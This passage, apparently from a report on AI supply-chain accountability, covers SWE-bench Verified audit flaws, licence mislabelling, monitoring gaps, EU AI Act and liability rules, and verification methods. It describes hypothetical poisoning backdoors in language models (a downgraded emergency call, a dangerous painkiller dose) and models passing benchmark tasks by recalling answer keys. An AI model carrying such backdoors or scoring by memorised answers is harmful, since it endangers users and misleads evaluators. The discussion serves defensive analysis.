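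OpenAI tried to remove this problem in 2024. It had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely cited scores on it when announcing new models, and OpenAI used the scores to track progress under its safety framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

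- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests loaded a function by the name "get_annotation", which the bug report didn't mention, so a working fix that used another name would fail.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These checked for things that the task hadn't asked for. One original fix had solved three separate problems, but the task described only one of them and the tests covered all three.
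- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a capable model often failed them. This selection concentrates the flaws, as the filter in Humanity's Last Exam does. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500, but it would have missed any flaws in tasks that o3 could solve.

These flaws mattered more as models improved. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failed tasks. If a model with that score had failed all 82 flawed tasks, only about 13 of its failures would have been real, leaving a better programmer almost no room to raise the score honestly.

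A model could still pass some of the flawed tasks if it had seen the original fixes during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details from the release notes of the software that later introduced the setting. OpenAI also found that models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of original fixes or task descriptions. Like model B in the photo example, these models can gain points by knowing what the answer key contains.

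OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so it had an interest in whether people trusted the results. But it published specific examples that others can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark is called "Verified" because engineers vetted its tasks in 2024. They removed many faulty tasks but missed others, some of which became obvious only once models had solved most of the rest.

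### Licence labels

Descriptions of datasets can repeat honest mistakes in the same way. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. They traced the datasets to their original sources and compared the terms there with the labels on popular hosting sites. They reported that these sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had an error rate above 50%.

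Suppose a university publishes a collection of medical questions for non-commercial use only. Someone uploads a copy to a hosting site and selects a licence that permits any use. A company builds a medical chatbot using the copy, runs a program that copies the licence listed on the site into its AI bill of materials, and signs the result. The signature is valid and the bill of materials matches the site, but the company may be breaking the university's terms.

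A wrong licence is more likely to mislead a careful buyer than a missing one, because the buyer can see an empty field and ask about it. The person who uploaded the copy could have avoided the mistake most easily, by reading the original terms. The company could also have caught it by tracing the dataset back to the university, but this takes longer for a collection assembled from hundreds of datasets, each with its own terms.

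### Data problems that appear after deployment

Mistakes in data often go unnoticed until people are using the finished system. To study how this happens, Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several countries in East and West Africa for their 2021 paper *Data Cascades*. The practitioners worked on high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation. The paper defines a data cascade as a series of events in which a data problem causes growing harm at later stages.

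Of the people the researchers interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade. This doesn't mean that 92% of AI projects fail in this way, because someone who has worked on ten projects needs only one bad experience to count. The researchers also chose people in demanding fields where good data is often scarce, and relied on the interviewees' memories.

The delay is more relevant to recording tools than the exact percentage. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, especially when real-world conditions differed from those in the training data. For example, a team might train a model on clear photos and later use it with cameras that have become dusty or moved out of position. The usual test scores gave little warning because they measured how well the model fitted data the team already had.

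Many of these cascades could have been avoided if subject experts had examined the data earlier and the people collecting it had learned what the model needed. The interviewees often had little incentive to do this work, because employers and colleagues gave more credit for building models than for improving data.

### Why dashboards miss bad answers

Operators usually monitor a running system on a dashboard that shows latency (how long replies take) and the error rate (how many requests fail). These figures reveal a crashed server within minutes, but not a wrong answer, because the system can deliver it as quickly and reliably as a right one. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the observability gap. AI systems often get worse without crashing, and ordinary monitoring can't trace a change in their behaviour to its cause.

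Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about its policies. A program called an embedding model converts each passage of the shop's documents into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and a search index stores the lists. When a customer asks about returns, the embedding model converts the question too, the index finds the closest passages, and a language model uses them to write a reply.

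An engineer upgrades the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index. The new model's numbers don't mean the same thing as the stored ones, so a question about returning shoes now brings up passages about gift cards and parking. The search still returns five passages in the usual time, the language model still writes a fluent reply, and the dashboard shows normal latency and no errors. If the new model's lists of numbers had been a different length from the stored ones, the search would probably have failed, and the engineer would have noticed immediately.

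Cesarano and Monperrus call the link between an index and its embedding model an undeclared coupling, because no standard software checks that the two belong together. A bill of materials could correctly list both components without showing that they no longer match.

Tightening a filter on the shop's documents can have a similar effect. If the filter starts to remove passages that mention chemicals, the chatbot may leave safety warnings out of its answers about cleaning products, even though every request still succeeds.

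Sometimes the change happens at another company, because many businesses use a language model through an online service whose provider can alter the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell over three months from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Customers who relied on this ability had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at everything.

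The shop could detect some of these problems by asking the chatbot the same questions every day and comparing its replies with stored answers. It could also log the version of each component with every reply. If the scores fell on the day of the upgrade, the shop could see from the log that the embedding model was a likely cause. The log wouldn't show changes that the language model's provider didn't announce, but the daily questions might still reveal their effects.

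This check also relies on reference answers, which someone has to keep correct. Cesarano and Monperrus note that companies use logs from running systems to build new tests. If the shop took its reference answers from replies that customers hadn't complained about, it could store a plausible mistake as the right answer. Correct answers can also go out of date. If the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updated the stored answer, the check would report a fault when the chatbot correctly said 14 days.

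## What laws and official guidance require of each party

In most of these cases, the people who could have vetted an input had no clear legal duty to do so. European law is beginning to require some vetting, while US federal policy leaves most of it to individual agencies. The hypothetical failure below falls under both.

In January 2028, a company sells a regional fire service a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The company built the program by fine-tuning an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, on past calls that its staff had checked. But the model's developer had unknowingly trained the model on a few hundred poisoned web documents. As a result, the program gives low priority to any call that mentions a certain housing estate. The company's signed bill of materials correctly lists the model and its hash. One night a fire breaks out on the estate,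 the fire engine arrives late and a resident suffers burns.

The main European rules, discussed in turn below, would apply as follows.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Is an accurate record of the poisoned model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (event logs) | 2 December 2027 | The company | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 11 (technical documentation) | 2 December 2027 | The company | Only if it also demonstrates compliance with Articles 10 and 15 |
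| AI Act, Article 10 (data quality) | 2 December 2027 | The company | No, but the duty may not reach the developer's data |
| AI Act, Article 15 (poisoning) | 2 December 2027 | The company | No |
| AI Act, Article 25 (suppliers) | 2 December 2027 | The company and the developer | Largely yes |
| AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025 | The developer | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | The company | No |
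| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The company, and sometimes the developer | No |

### Why the example is set in 2028

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls (Annex III). Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by other EU safety laws (Annex I).

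These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The high-risk requirements apply later to older designs. If the company had sold its first copy in November 2027, it could have kept selling identical copies without meeting the requirements until it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the fire service's program, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's tool for screening applicants has no final deadline.

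### Record-keeping: Articles 11 and 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The fire service's log might show when the call arrived and the low priority the program gave it. Investigators could see from it that calls from one estate kept getting low rankings, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to examine the training data.

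The Act has more specific logging rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, their logs must record which reference database was used for each check. If that database had the wrong name beside a photo, the log could accurately record the database and the resulting match, even though the match was false.

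Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the origin of the training data and any use of other people's pretrained models. The documentation must also demonstrate that the system meets the Act's other high-risk requirements, so a perfect inventory of data and models would be inadequate without evidence of measures against poisoning. An accurate account of reasonable tests could be enough, even if those tests missed the backdoor.

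For this type of system, the company assesses its own compliance before the sale, and no outside assessor has to approve the system. National authorities can ask for the documentation later.

### Data quality and poisoning: Articles 10 and 15

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. If its system were high-risk, a manufacturer that never checked labels like those on the weld photos would struggle to meet this standard. The requirement also covers wrong reference answers in test data.

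The company checked its own call transcripts, but it's less clear whether it must also answer for the text the developer used. Article 10 requires any datasets used to develop a high-risk system to be suitable, without specifying who used them. A broad reading would make the company responsible for a vast collection of web text that it may never have been able to see, while a narrow reading would limit its responsibility to the transcripts. The company must also identify gaps in its data that prevent compliance, and a lack of information about the developer's text might be one.

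Even the broad reading might not cover this flaw. A corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 100 million is almost free of errors by ordinary standards, but 250 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised third parties. Where appropriate, the company must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. Recording the model's hash wouldn't do this, because the model was already poisoned when the company downloaded it.

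Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test, though, only measures that suit the circumstances and risks. A company that scanned the model for triggers, tested it on varied calls and had dispatchers review low rankings might comply even if it missed the backdoor. A company that did nothing would struggle to argue that no measures were appropriate for a system that people's lives depend on. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

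### What the company can ask of its suppliers: Article 25

The company could assess the model more easily if the developer explained how it filtered its training data. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this extends the Act's duties beyond the businesses that sell or use high-risk systems to those that supply the parts.

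The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies. An older version of the text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, lists systems, tools, services, components and processes but not models. The addition may only clarify the existing rule, since CERRE had already counted models as components. The amendments also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

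Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components don't need such an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards. The exemption would cover the people behind a free vulnerability scanner like Trivy, and probably those who publish an open dataset. But it excludes general-purpose models, which include most large language models. The developer in the example would therefore need a written agreement with the company, even though the company could download the weights without contacting the developer.

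Article 25 doesn't specify how the developer of a free model should make contracts with thousands of users it has never met. The developer could perhaps publish standard terms beside the weights, and the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. A company whose supplier ignores its messages would have to use another model or risk a breach.

An agreement also wouldn't guarantee a sound model. The developer could honour it by providing an accurate description of its data and filters, without knowing that some of the documents were poisoned.

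If the company instead adapts a finished general-purpose AI system to rank emergency calls, it takes over legal responsibility as the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company targeted access for testing. The original provider wouldn't know about this backdoor, but the company might find it through testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

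### What the model's developer must document: Article 53

Article 53 has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires them to do four things:

- Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
- Give information to companies that build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

The documentation for the authorities includes how the developer obtained and filtered its data, and any measures it took to detect unsuitable sources. This comes close to a vetting report. But a developer that used ordinary web filters could describe them fully and accurately, and the model would still have been trained on the poisoned documents.

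Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among the Act's open-source exemptions. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* points out that the licence has to be free and open-source, so publishing a model's weights isn't enough to exempt it.

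Article 53 doesn't require the developer of an exempt open model to inform the companies that build on it. But if one of those companies uses the model in a high-risk system, Article 25 requires a written agreement covering much the same information.

Fine-tuning could make the company responsible for the model as well as the program. BDO reports that the Commission sets the threshold for this at more than a third of the computing power used for the original model. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens and the company fine-tuned the whole model on 100 million, the company would have used roughly 0.001% as much computing power, so the developer would remain responsible for the model.

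### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which would include the program if the company sold it as software to run on the fire service's computers. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 13(5), manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they add other people's components, so that these don't compromise the product's security. This duty also covers open-source components that their makers published outside any commercial activity.

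As CISA notes, the law also requires a software bill of materials. It must list at least the components the product uses directly. An accurate list doesn't satisfy the separate duty of due diligence.

The law's recitals give examples of a manufacturer's due diligence, such as checking that a component carries the EU's conformity mark, receives regular security updates and has no flaws listed in vulnerability databases. The poisoned model could pass all of these checks because nobody had discovered the backdoor. The recitals also mention additional security tests, which would have a better chance of finding it.

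The law's definition of software refers to computer code, so it's arguable whether a file of weights counts as a component. The company would still have to assess the security risks of the complete program.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only if the company's formal declaration of conformity covers those requirements, which include measures against poisoning where appropriate. That condition should make it harder for a company to satisfy Article 15 with a more general security assessment that pays little attention to poisoning.

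### Who pays for the harm

Fines under these laws wouldn't compensate the resident. The new Product Liability Directive would help more, because it holds manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will apply to many AI systems about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

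The resident could claim for the burns and for damage to private property. She would generally have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The company couldn't defend itself by producing a correct bill of materials, or reduce what it owed her by blaming whoever planted the poisoned documents.

The company's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the backdoor with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it sold the program. Courts would consider what experts in general could have discovered, so the company's own ignorance wouldn't be enough. The resident could cite Microsoft's scanner as evidence that the backdoor was discoverable, and the company could reply that the scanner was reliable on only one type of backdoor. National law may also rule out this defence.

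Good records could help the resident more than the company. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the identity of the base model. If the company refuses, the court must presume the program was defective. It must presume the same if the program failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A breach of Article 15 might therefore make her claim much easier to prove.

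The developer could be liable too, since the directive also covers makers of defective components. If both were liable, the resident could claim the full amount from either, and the one that paid could usually try to recover a share from the other.

But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a group of volunteers had published the model, the resident could claim from the company but not from the volunteers. If a business had released the weights for free to attract customers to its paid services, a court might have to decide whether that was a commercial activity. It is also uncertain whether the supplier of a poisoned dataset could be liable, because under the directive's recitals information is not a product.

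The directive doesn't cover every kind of harm. If the same sort of backdoor had made a recruitment program reject qualified applicants, the applicants would need to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The fire service couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses either, because only individuals can claim under it.

### Official guidance on bills of materials

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list of contents for AI bills of materials is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet at least some of their duties under the AI Act. This is plausible for Article 11, which, like the list, calls for information such as the origin of datasets, but following the list would help much less with Article 15.

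The G7 list includes a model's lineage, the earlier models it came from. If someone discovered the backdoor after the fire, other companies could search their inventories for the same base model and withdraw affected products. But the company could have completed this field correctly in January 2028 and the housing estate would have been in just as much danger.

CISA's more general list for software, published two months later, adds no special fields for AI. It lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which could mean datasets and perhaps weights. It also advises them to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, so a customer who saw "unknown" beside a dataset's origin would at least know to ask about it.

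The document does not cover methods for confirming that a list is accurate and complete, though CISA suggests searching the finished software for components that the list omits. Such a search could find an undeclared package, but not a backdoor in a model that the list already includes.

### Federal policy in the United States

Until January 2026, US agencies had to obtain a signed form from the producer before using certain software. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), the form was a self-attestation, so the government relied on the producer's own statement about its security practices.

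Vought (2026), the White House budget director, ended the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, arguing that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Each agency head is now responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and choose checks that suit their risks. They can still ask for the form or a bill of materials.

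A federal firefighting agency that bought the program would have to list it in its inventory, but a correct entry for the poisoned program could satisfy that duty. The memo also tells agencies to validate a supplier's security based on a risk assessment, but it doesn't mention training data. The old form probably wouldn't have prevented the failure either, since the company could have signed it honestly. Still, an agency that drops the form without adding its own checks will know even less about what it buys.

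The US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in the US and abroad give more specific but non-binding advice in *AI Data Security* (May 2025). They advise developers to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before using it. For a model that someone else trained, they advise seeking assurances about its training data and considering a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised sources. The developer in the example could truthfully have signed that certificate, because nobody yet knew about the poisoned documents.

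## Who should check the inputs: the competing arguments

The law divides responsibility for checking inputs among several parties but does not settle who is best placed to do it. The main candidates are the producer of an artifact, the hub that distributes it, the tool that records it, the company that deploys the finished system, and an independent verifier. The choice is hardest when the deploying company is small and the artifact is a large model.

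Suppose a five-person firm makes software for dental practices. It downloads an open-weight model and builds it into a program that drafts replies to patients' messages. The model's developer trained it on billions of web pages and hasn't published them. A stranger had planted a few hundred documents among those pages, so the model recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller whenever a message mentions a certain brand of mouthwash. Neither the developer nor the firm knows this.

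### The producer, and where prevention costs least

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a way to decide who should be liable when more than one party could have prevented an accident. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted simple rules of strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. The law would hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can keep the total cost of accidents lowest. That total includes the costs of injuries, precautions, spreading losses, and running the legal system. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important work on the theory of tort law (the law of compensation for harm) in fifty years.

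The developer seems able to prevent poisoned training data at the lowest cost, because it has the documents and screening them once would protect everyone who uses the model. The dental firm doesn't have the documents, so it can't screen them, but it can take a different precaution, such as having a dentist approve every draft that mentions a medicine.

In an invented example, the expected harm without any precautions is €10,000 for each firm that uses the model. The developer can spend €2 million on screening that prevents half of the harm, and each firm can spend €3,000 on reviewing drafts, which prevents 70% of it. The table shows the cost of precautions plus the remaining harm, assuming that the two precautions work independently.

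| Who takes precautions | Total cost with 1,000 firms | Total cost with 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €10 million | €100 million |
| The developer | €7 million | €52 million |
| The firms | €6 million | €60 million |
| Both | €6.5 million | €47 million |

If 1,000 firms use a model, it's cheapest to have only the firms screen the data. At 10,000 firms, screening by the developer alone is cheaper than screening by the firms alone, because the developer's costs don't rise with the number of users, but it's cheapest for both to screen. The case for making the developer screen the data therefore gets stronger as a model becomes more popular.

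The table leaves out the cost of spreading losses. One serious claim could bankrupt the dental firm, while a large developer could spread the cost over many customers. This is another reason to make a large developer liable, but it wouldn't apply to two volunteers who released a model for free.

Developers are well placed to find flaws in their models but have less incentive to look for them. A flawed model can damage a developer's reputation, but patients suffer most of the harm, and a thorough search might delay the release. Liability would strengthen the incentive, perhaps too much. A Federalist Society article makes this objection about factories, which have the best information about their own pollution but, if held liable, may overinvest in safety and pass the cost on to customers. The developer of a free model might instead stop releasing it.

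A narrower duty would reduce that risk. The developer could be responsible for precautions only it can take, such as screening the data and disclosing how it did so, but not for every use of the model.

### The deploying company and the end-to-end argument

The classic argument for checking at the point of use comes from computer networking. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Errors can occur when the first computer reads its disk, when software copies the data in memory, when the network carries it, or when the second computer writes it to its own disk. Engineers could make each step more reliable, but the program would still have to check the finished copy.

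They therefore recommend checking the file at the end of the transfer. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents. If this doesn't match the original's checksum, the program sends the file again. This check covers every step of the transfer, including steps nobody thought of.

A network at MIT showed the danger of relying on partial checks. It verified each packet of data on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But about once in every million bytes, one gateway swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. Over time, this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

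For the dental firm, the hub's scan and the hash of the download are intermediate checks. Only the firm knows that its program will write to patients and that a wrong dose is one of the worst mistakes it could make. If a dentist reviews every draft that includes a dose, the backdoor is much less likely to hurt anyone, even though nobody knows about the mouthwash. The review also catches ordinary errors.

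One weakness of the comparison with file transfer is that the copying program has the original file's checksum, while the firm has no correct version of the model to compare with. If one message in 2,000 mentions the mouthwash and the firm tests the program on 500 realistic messages, there is only about a 22% chance that any of them contains the trigger. Dentists can review doses because they already know the right answer, but they would have no such reference for a backdoor that subtly discouraged patients from booking check-ups.

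Saltzer and colleagues argue that some functions need the knowledge of the parties at the ends, but not that those parties always know enough by themselves. They also warn designers to identify the ends carefully. In a live phone call, listeners can ask the speaker to repeat a lost word, so the network shouldn't delay the conversation to recover it. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. In the dental example, the dentist should make the last check, one step before the patient, because most patients can't judge a dose.

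### What a hub can do for everyone

The end-to-end argument still leaves a role for checks along the way. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. A sender who relied entirely on the final check would have to resend large files repeatedly. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some reliability inside the network is worthwhile, although it needn't be perfect.

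A hub such as Hugging Face can provide this partial protection. It sees every upload and change, so it can notice an account imitating a famous developer or the same malicious template in several repositories, while the dental firm sees only the model it downloaded. A single search by the hub also saves thousands of users from each doing their own.

The hub has mixed incentives to check what it hosts. Users prefer a hub they can trust, but strict rules may drive publishers to a competitor, and the hub suffers little if a patient is harmed. It also doesn't know how people will use each artifact. If it removed every dataset that contained malicious code, developers of malware scanners would lose useful training examples. Saltzer and colleagues raise the same problem about networks, where a shared service burdens applications that don't need it and often has less information than they do.

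A hub can avoid much of this problem by removing only what is harmful in almost any use, such as a template with hidden instructions for agents to run a stranger's program. That wouldn't help the dental firm much, because the hub has the model's weights but not its training documents. It could scan for some types of trigger but couldn't look for the planted text.

### Why each party expects another to check

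People who build AI systems often assume that someone else is responsible for preventing harm. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 of them, all but one of them men. They found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals. The group included employees of eight companies, researchers from three universities and contributors to six open-source projects, across four continents.

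The participants generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually placed the responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain. A developer of general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment who can't stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing parts didn't accept full responsibility for those parts, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A technical lead who worked closer to users was relieved that program managers dealt with them for him.

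One team gave the job of writing its first model card to a contractor, and other participants saw documentation as administrative work that nobody wanted. This makes a model card hard to rely on, since its author may know little about the model and have no authority to investigate.

One engineer looked closely at her data after a client asked her team for "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers who started at 6 a.m. and finished at 9 p.m., and she realised the system would monitor when they took breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to inspect the videos.

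The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews were also about social harms in general, not poisoned data. But the same attitudes could easily leave the dental model unchecked if the developer expected its users to test it and the firm expected the developer to have screened the documents.

Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward. Developers could keep the present division of labour but pass a model card along the chain, with each party adding what it knows. Companies could strengthen the links between them through contracts and by routinely questioning their suppliers. Or they could stop building general parts for unknown users and work closely with the people a system will affect. One health-care team met weekly with community health workers for 19 months to design a patient intake form. This approach produces software that suits its users,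 but the dental firm couldn't train its own large model that way.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give structural reasons for the problem. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps one step beyond, but little about the rest of the chain. They call this limit the accountability horizon. A model's developer can't foresee every use of it, and a firm that builds on the model can't see how it was made, so neither knows enough to assess the whole risk. Bargaining power is also uneven, because losing one small customer hardly affects a large developer, while that customer may have built its whole product on the developer's model.

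Cobbe and colleagues warn against giving duties to parties who can't fulfil them. They criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act because it could have made a downstream company responsible for how a model was trained, while the developer who trained it had no obligations. Such a company might be tempted to claim compliance it couldn't demonstrate. The final Act's rules on supplier agreements and general-purpose models partly address this criticism.

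A duty limited to what a party can influence would be fairer. The EU's highest court has taken this approach in data protection law, where several parties can share responsibility for a chain of processing, but each is usually responsible only for the stages it influences. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The business using the system would still be mainly responsible. The dental firm would have to review the program's drafts and ask the developer about its data, but not vouch for billions of web pages.

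Proving who caused a failure may still be hard. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Different combinations of data and models can produce the same behaviour, so an investigator can't always trace a bad answer to the component that caused it. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but a court might still have to decide whose component was defective.

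### Independent verifiers and the problem of trusting them

An independent verifier could build up expertise that the dental firm will never have and reuse it for many customers. It also has no product of its own to defend. But it needs funding and access to the training data, which the developer may refuse to give. If developers pay, a verifier that rejects too many models may lose business. If users pay, each has a reason to wait for another to pay first. A trade association could solve this waiting problem by collecting €500 from each of 1,000 firms to fund a €500,000 review.

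The firms would then have to trust the verifier and its tools. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how deep this problem goes. He tampered with a compiler, which is a program that turns human-readable source code into an executable file, the form a computer can run. His attack had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it.
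2. He made a second change so that the compiler would also recognise its own source code and put both changes into any new compiler built from it.
3. He compiled this source code, installed the resulting compiler, and removed both changes from the source.

The source code was now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler produced another malicious compiler. That compiler added the secret password to the login program. Someone could read the source code of both programs without finding anything wrong.

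Adding a checker moves the root of trust without eliminating it. If a verifier scans the dental model, the firm depends less on the developer but more on the scanner, the compiler that built it and the people who run it. In the Trivy attack, for example, users ran a security scanner that stole their credentials. Thompson suggests in the subtitle of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote a program may be more important than trusting a statement that it is free of hidden code.

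### Using a second compiler as a check

Two checkers can offer more protection than one if an attacker is unlikely to control both. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), this idea becomes a practical test for compilers. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with an earlier copy of itself. The test uses a second compiler, T:

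1. Compile A's source code with T to produce a new compiler, X.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with X, to produce Y.
3. Compare Y with A bit by bit.

X and A will usually be different files because different compilers made them. But if A has no hidden changes, both do what the same source code specifies, so they should produce the same output when they compile it. Y will then be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes and T doesn't insert them too, Y will differ from A.

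T can be a poor compiler, or even contain hidden malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. The defender can choose T after the attack, so the attacker can't easily prepare for it. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. Developers of another compiler, GNU Mes, later obtained identical files on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence because the three setups shared much of their software.

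Evron (2009) objected on a security mailing list that the chain of trust extends beyond compilers, and that people eventually have to accept something on faith. Wheeler replies that the test can cover other software too, although comparing hardware is much harder. He accepts that everyone has to trust other people, but he wants to make it possible to check that trust independently.

Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code. A harmful instruction in the source would pass, so someone still has to read the source. This is a big improvement over having to read the executable file, which is much harder, because programmers are used to reading source code.

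This kind of check is less useful for trained models. The dataset and training program correspond to the source code, so a reviewer could make a similar comparison if training were exactly repeatable. But even after a perfect match, the reviewer would have a vast collection of documents to read, and reading them all would not reveal traits passed on through subliminal learning.

Developers can still reduce the risk by regenerating suspicious training data with a model from another family, although the *Phantom Transfer* results suggest that this wouldn't be a complete defence.

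### Rebuilders and summary attestations

Independent rebuilders apply the same principle to software packages. SLSA describes organisations that take a package's source code, build it on their own isolated machines and publish the result separately. A rebuilder would not have used TanStack's cache, so the cache poisoning in the TanStack attack would not have affected its copy. Users could have protected themselves by downloading that copy. If the build was reproducible, anyone could also have compared the rebuilder's copy with the official one and noticed that they differed.

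A rebuilder can do something similar for a quantised model if the conversion is repeatable. Rebuilding the dental firm's original model is much harder, because the rebuilder would need the unpublished documents and enough computing power to repeat its training. Even then, the poisoned documents would give the rebuilt model the same backdoor.

Few organisations can examine every record for every component they use. With verification summary attestations, a verifier checks the build record, code reviews, vulnerability scans and other evidence against a policy, then signs a single statement of the result. Customers check that statement instead of repeating the work. SLSA distinguishes the evidence of what happened from the policy that determines whether it is good enough.

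Such a summary is convenient because it leaves out detail, and it would help a small firm greatly if the underlying evidence were strong. For an ordinary package, the verifier might have a Level 3 build record and a review of every change. For the dental model, it might have only a signature on the weights, the developer's description of its filters and a scan that recognises some triggers. A verifier could honestly approve the model under a policy that requires those three items. The firm would see a signed approval without the details it may need, even though nobody had shown that the training documents were free of poison.

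### Should a recording tool refuse unexamined inputs?

A recording tool is well placed to enforce a check because it receives the exact files a developer is about to use. AIBoMGen could refuse to train on a dataset unless the developer supplied a signed review. The main argument for refusal is that people ignore warnings, and a refusal would be harder to ignore. LAION's tags, for example, didn't keep sexual images out of Stable Diffusion's early training data.

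If a tool refused unreviewed inputs, developers could use a different tool or train without one. If the manufacturer in the weld example had trained without one, it would have had no record to search when the labeller confessed. Refusal would lose information about the inputs that most need tracking. It might also encourage superficial reviews, since a developer who needed a review to start training could pay someone to glance at ten examples and sign a form.

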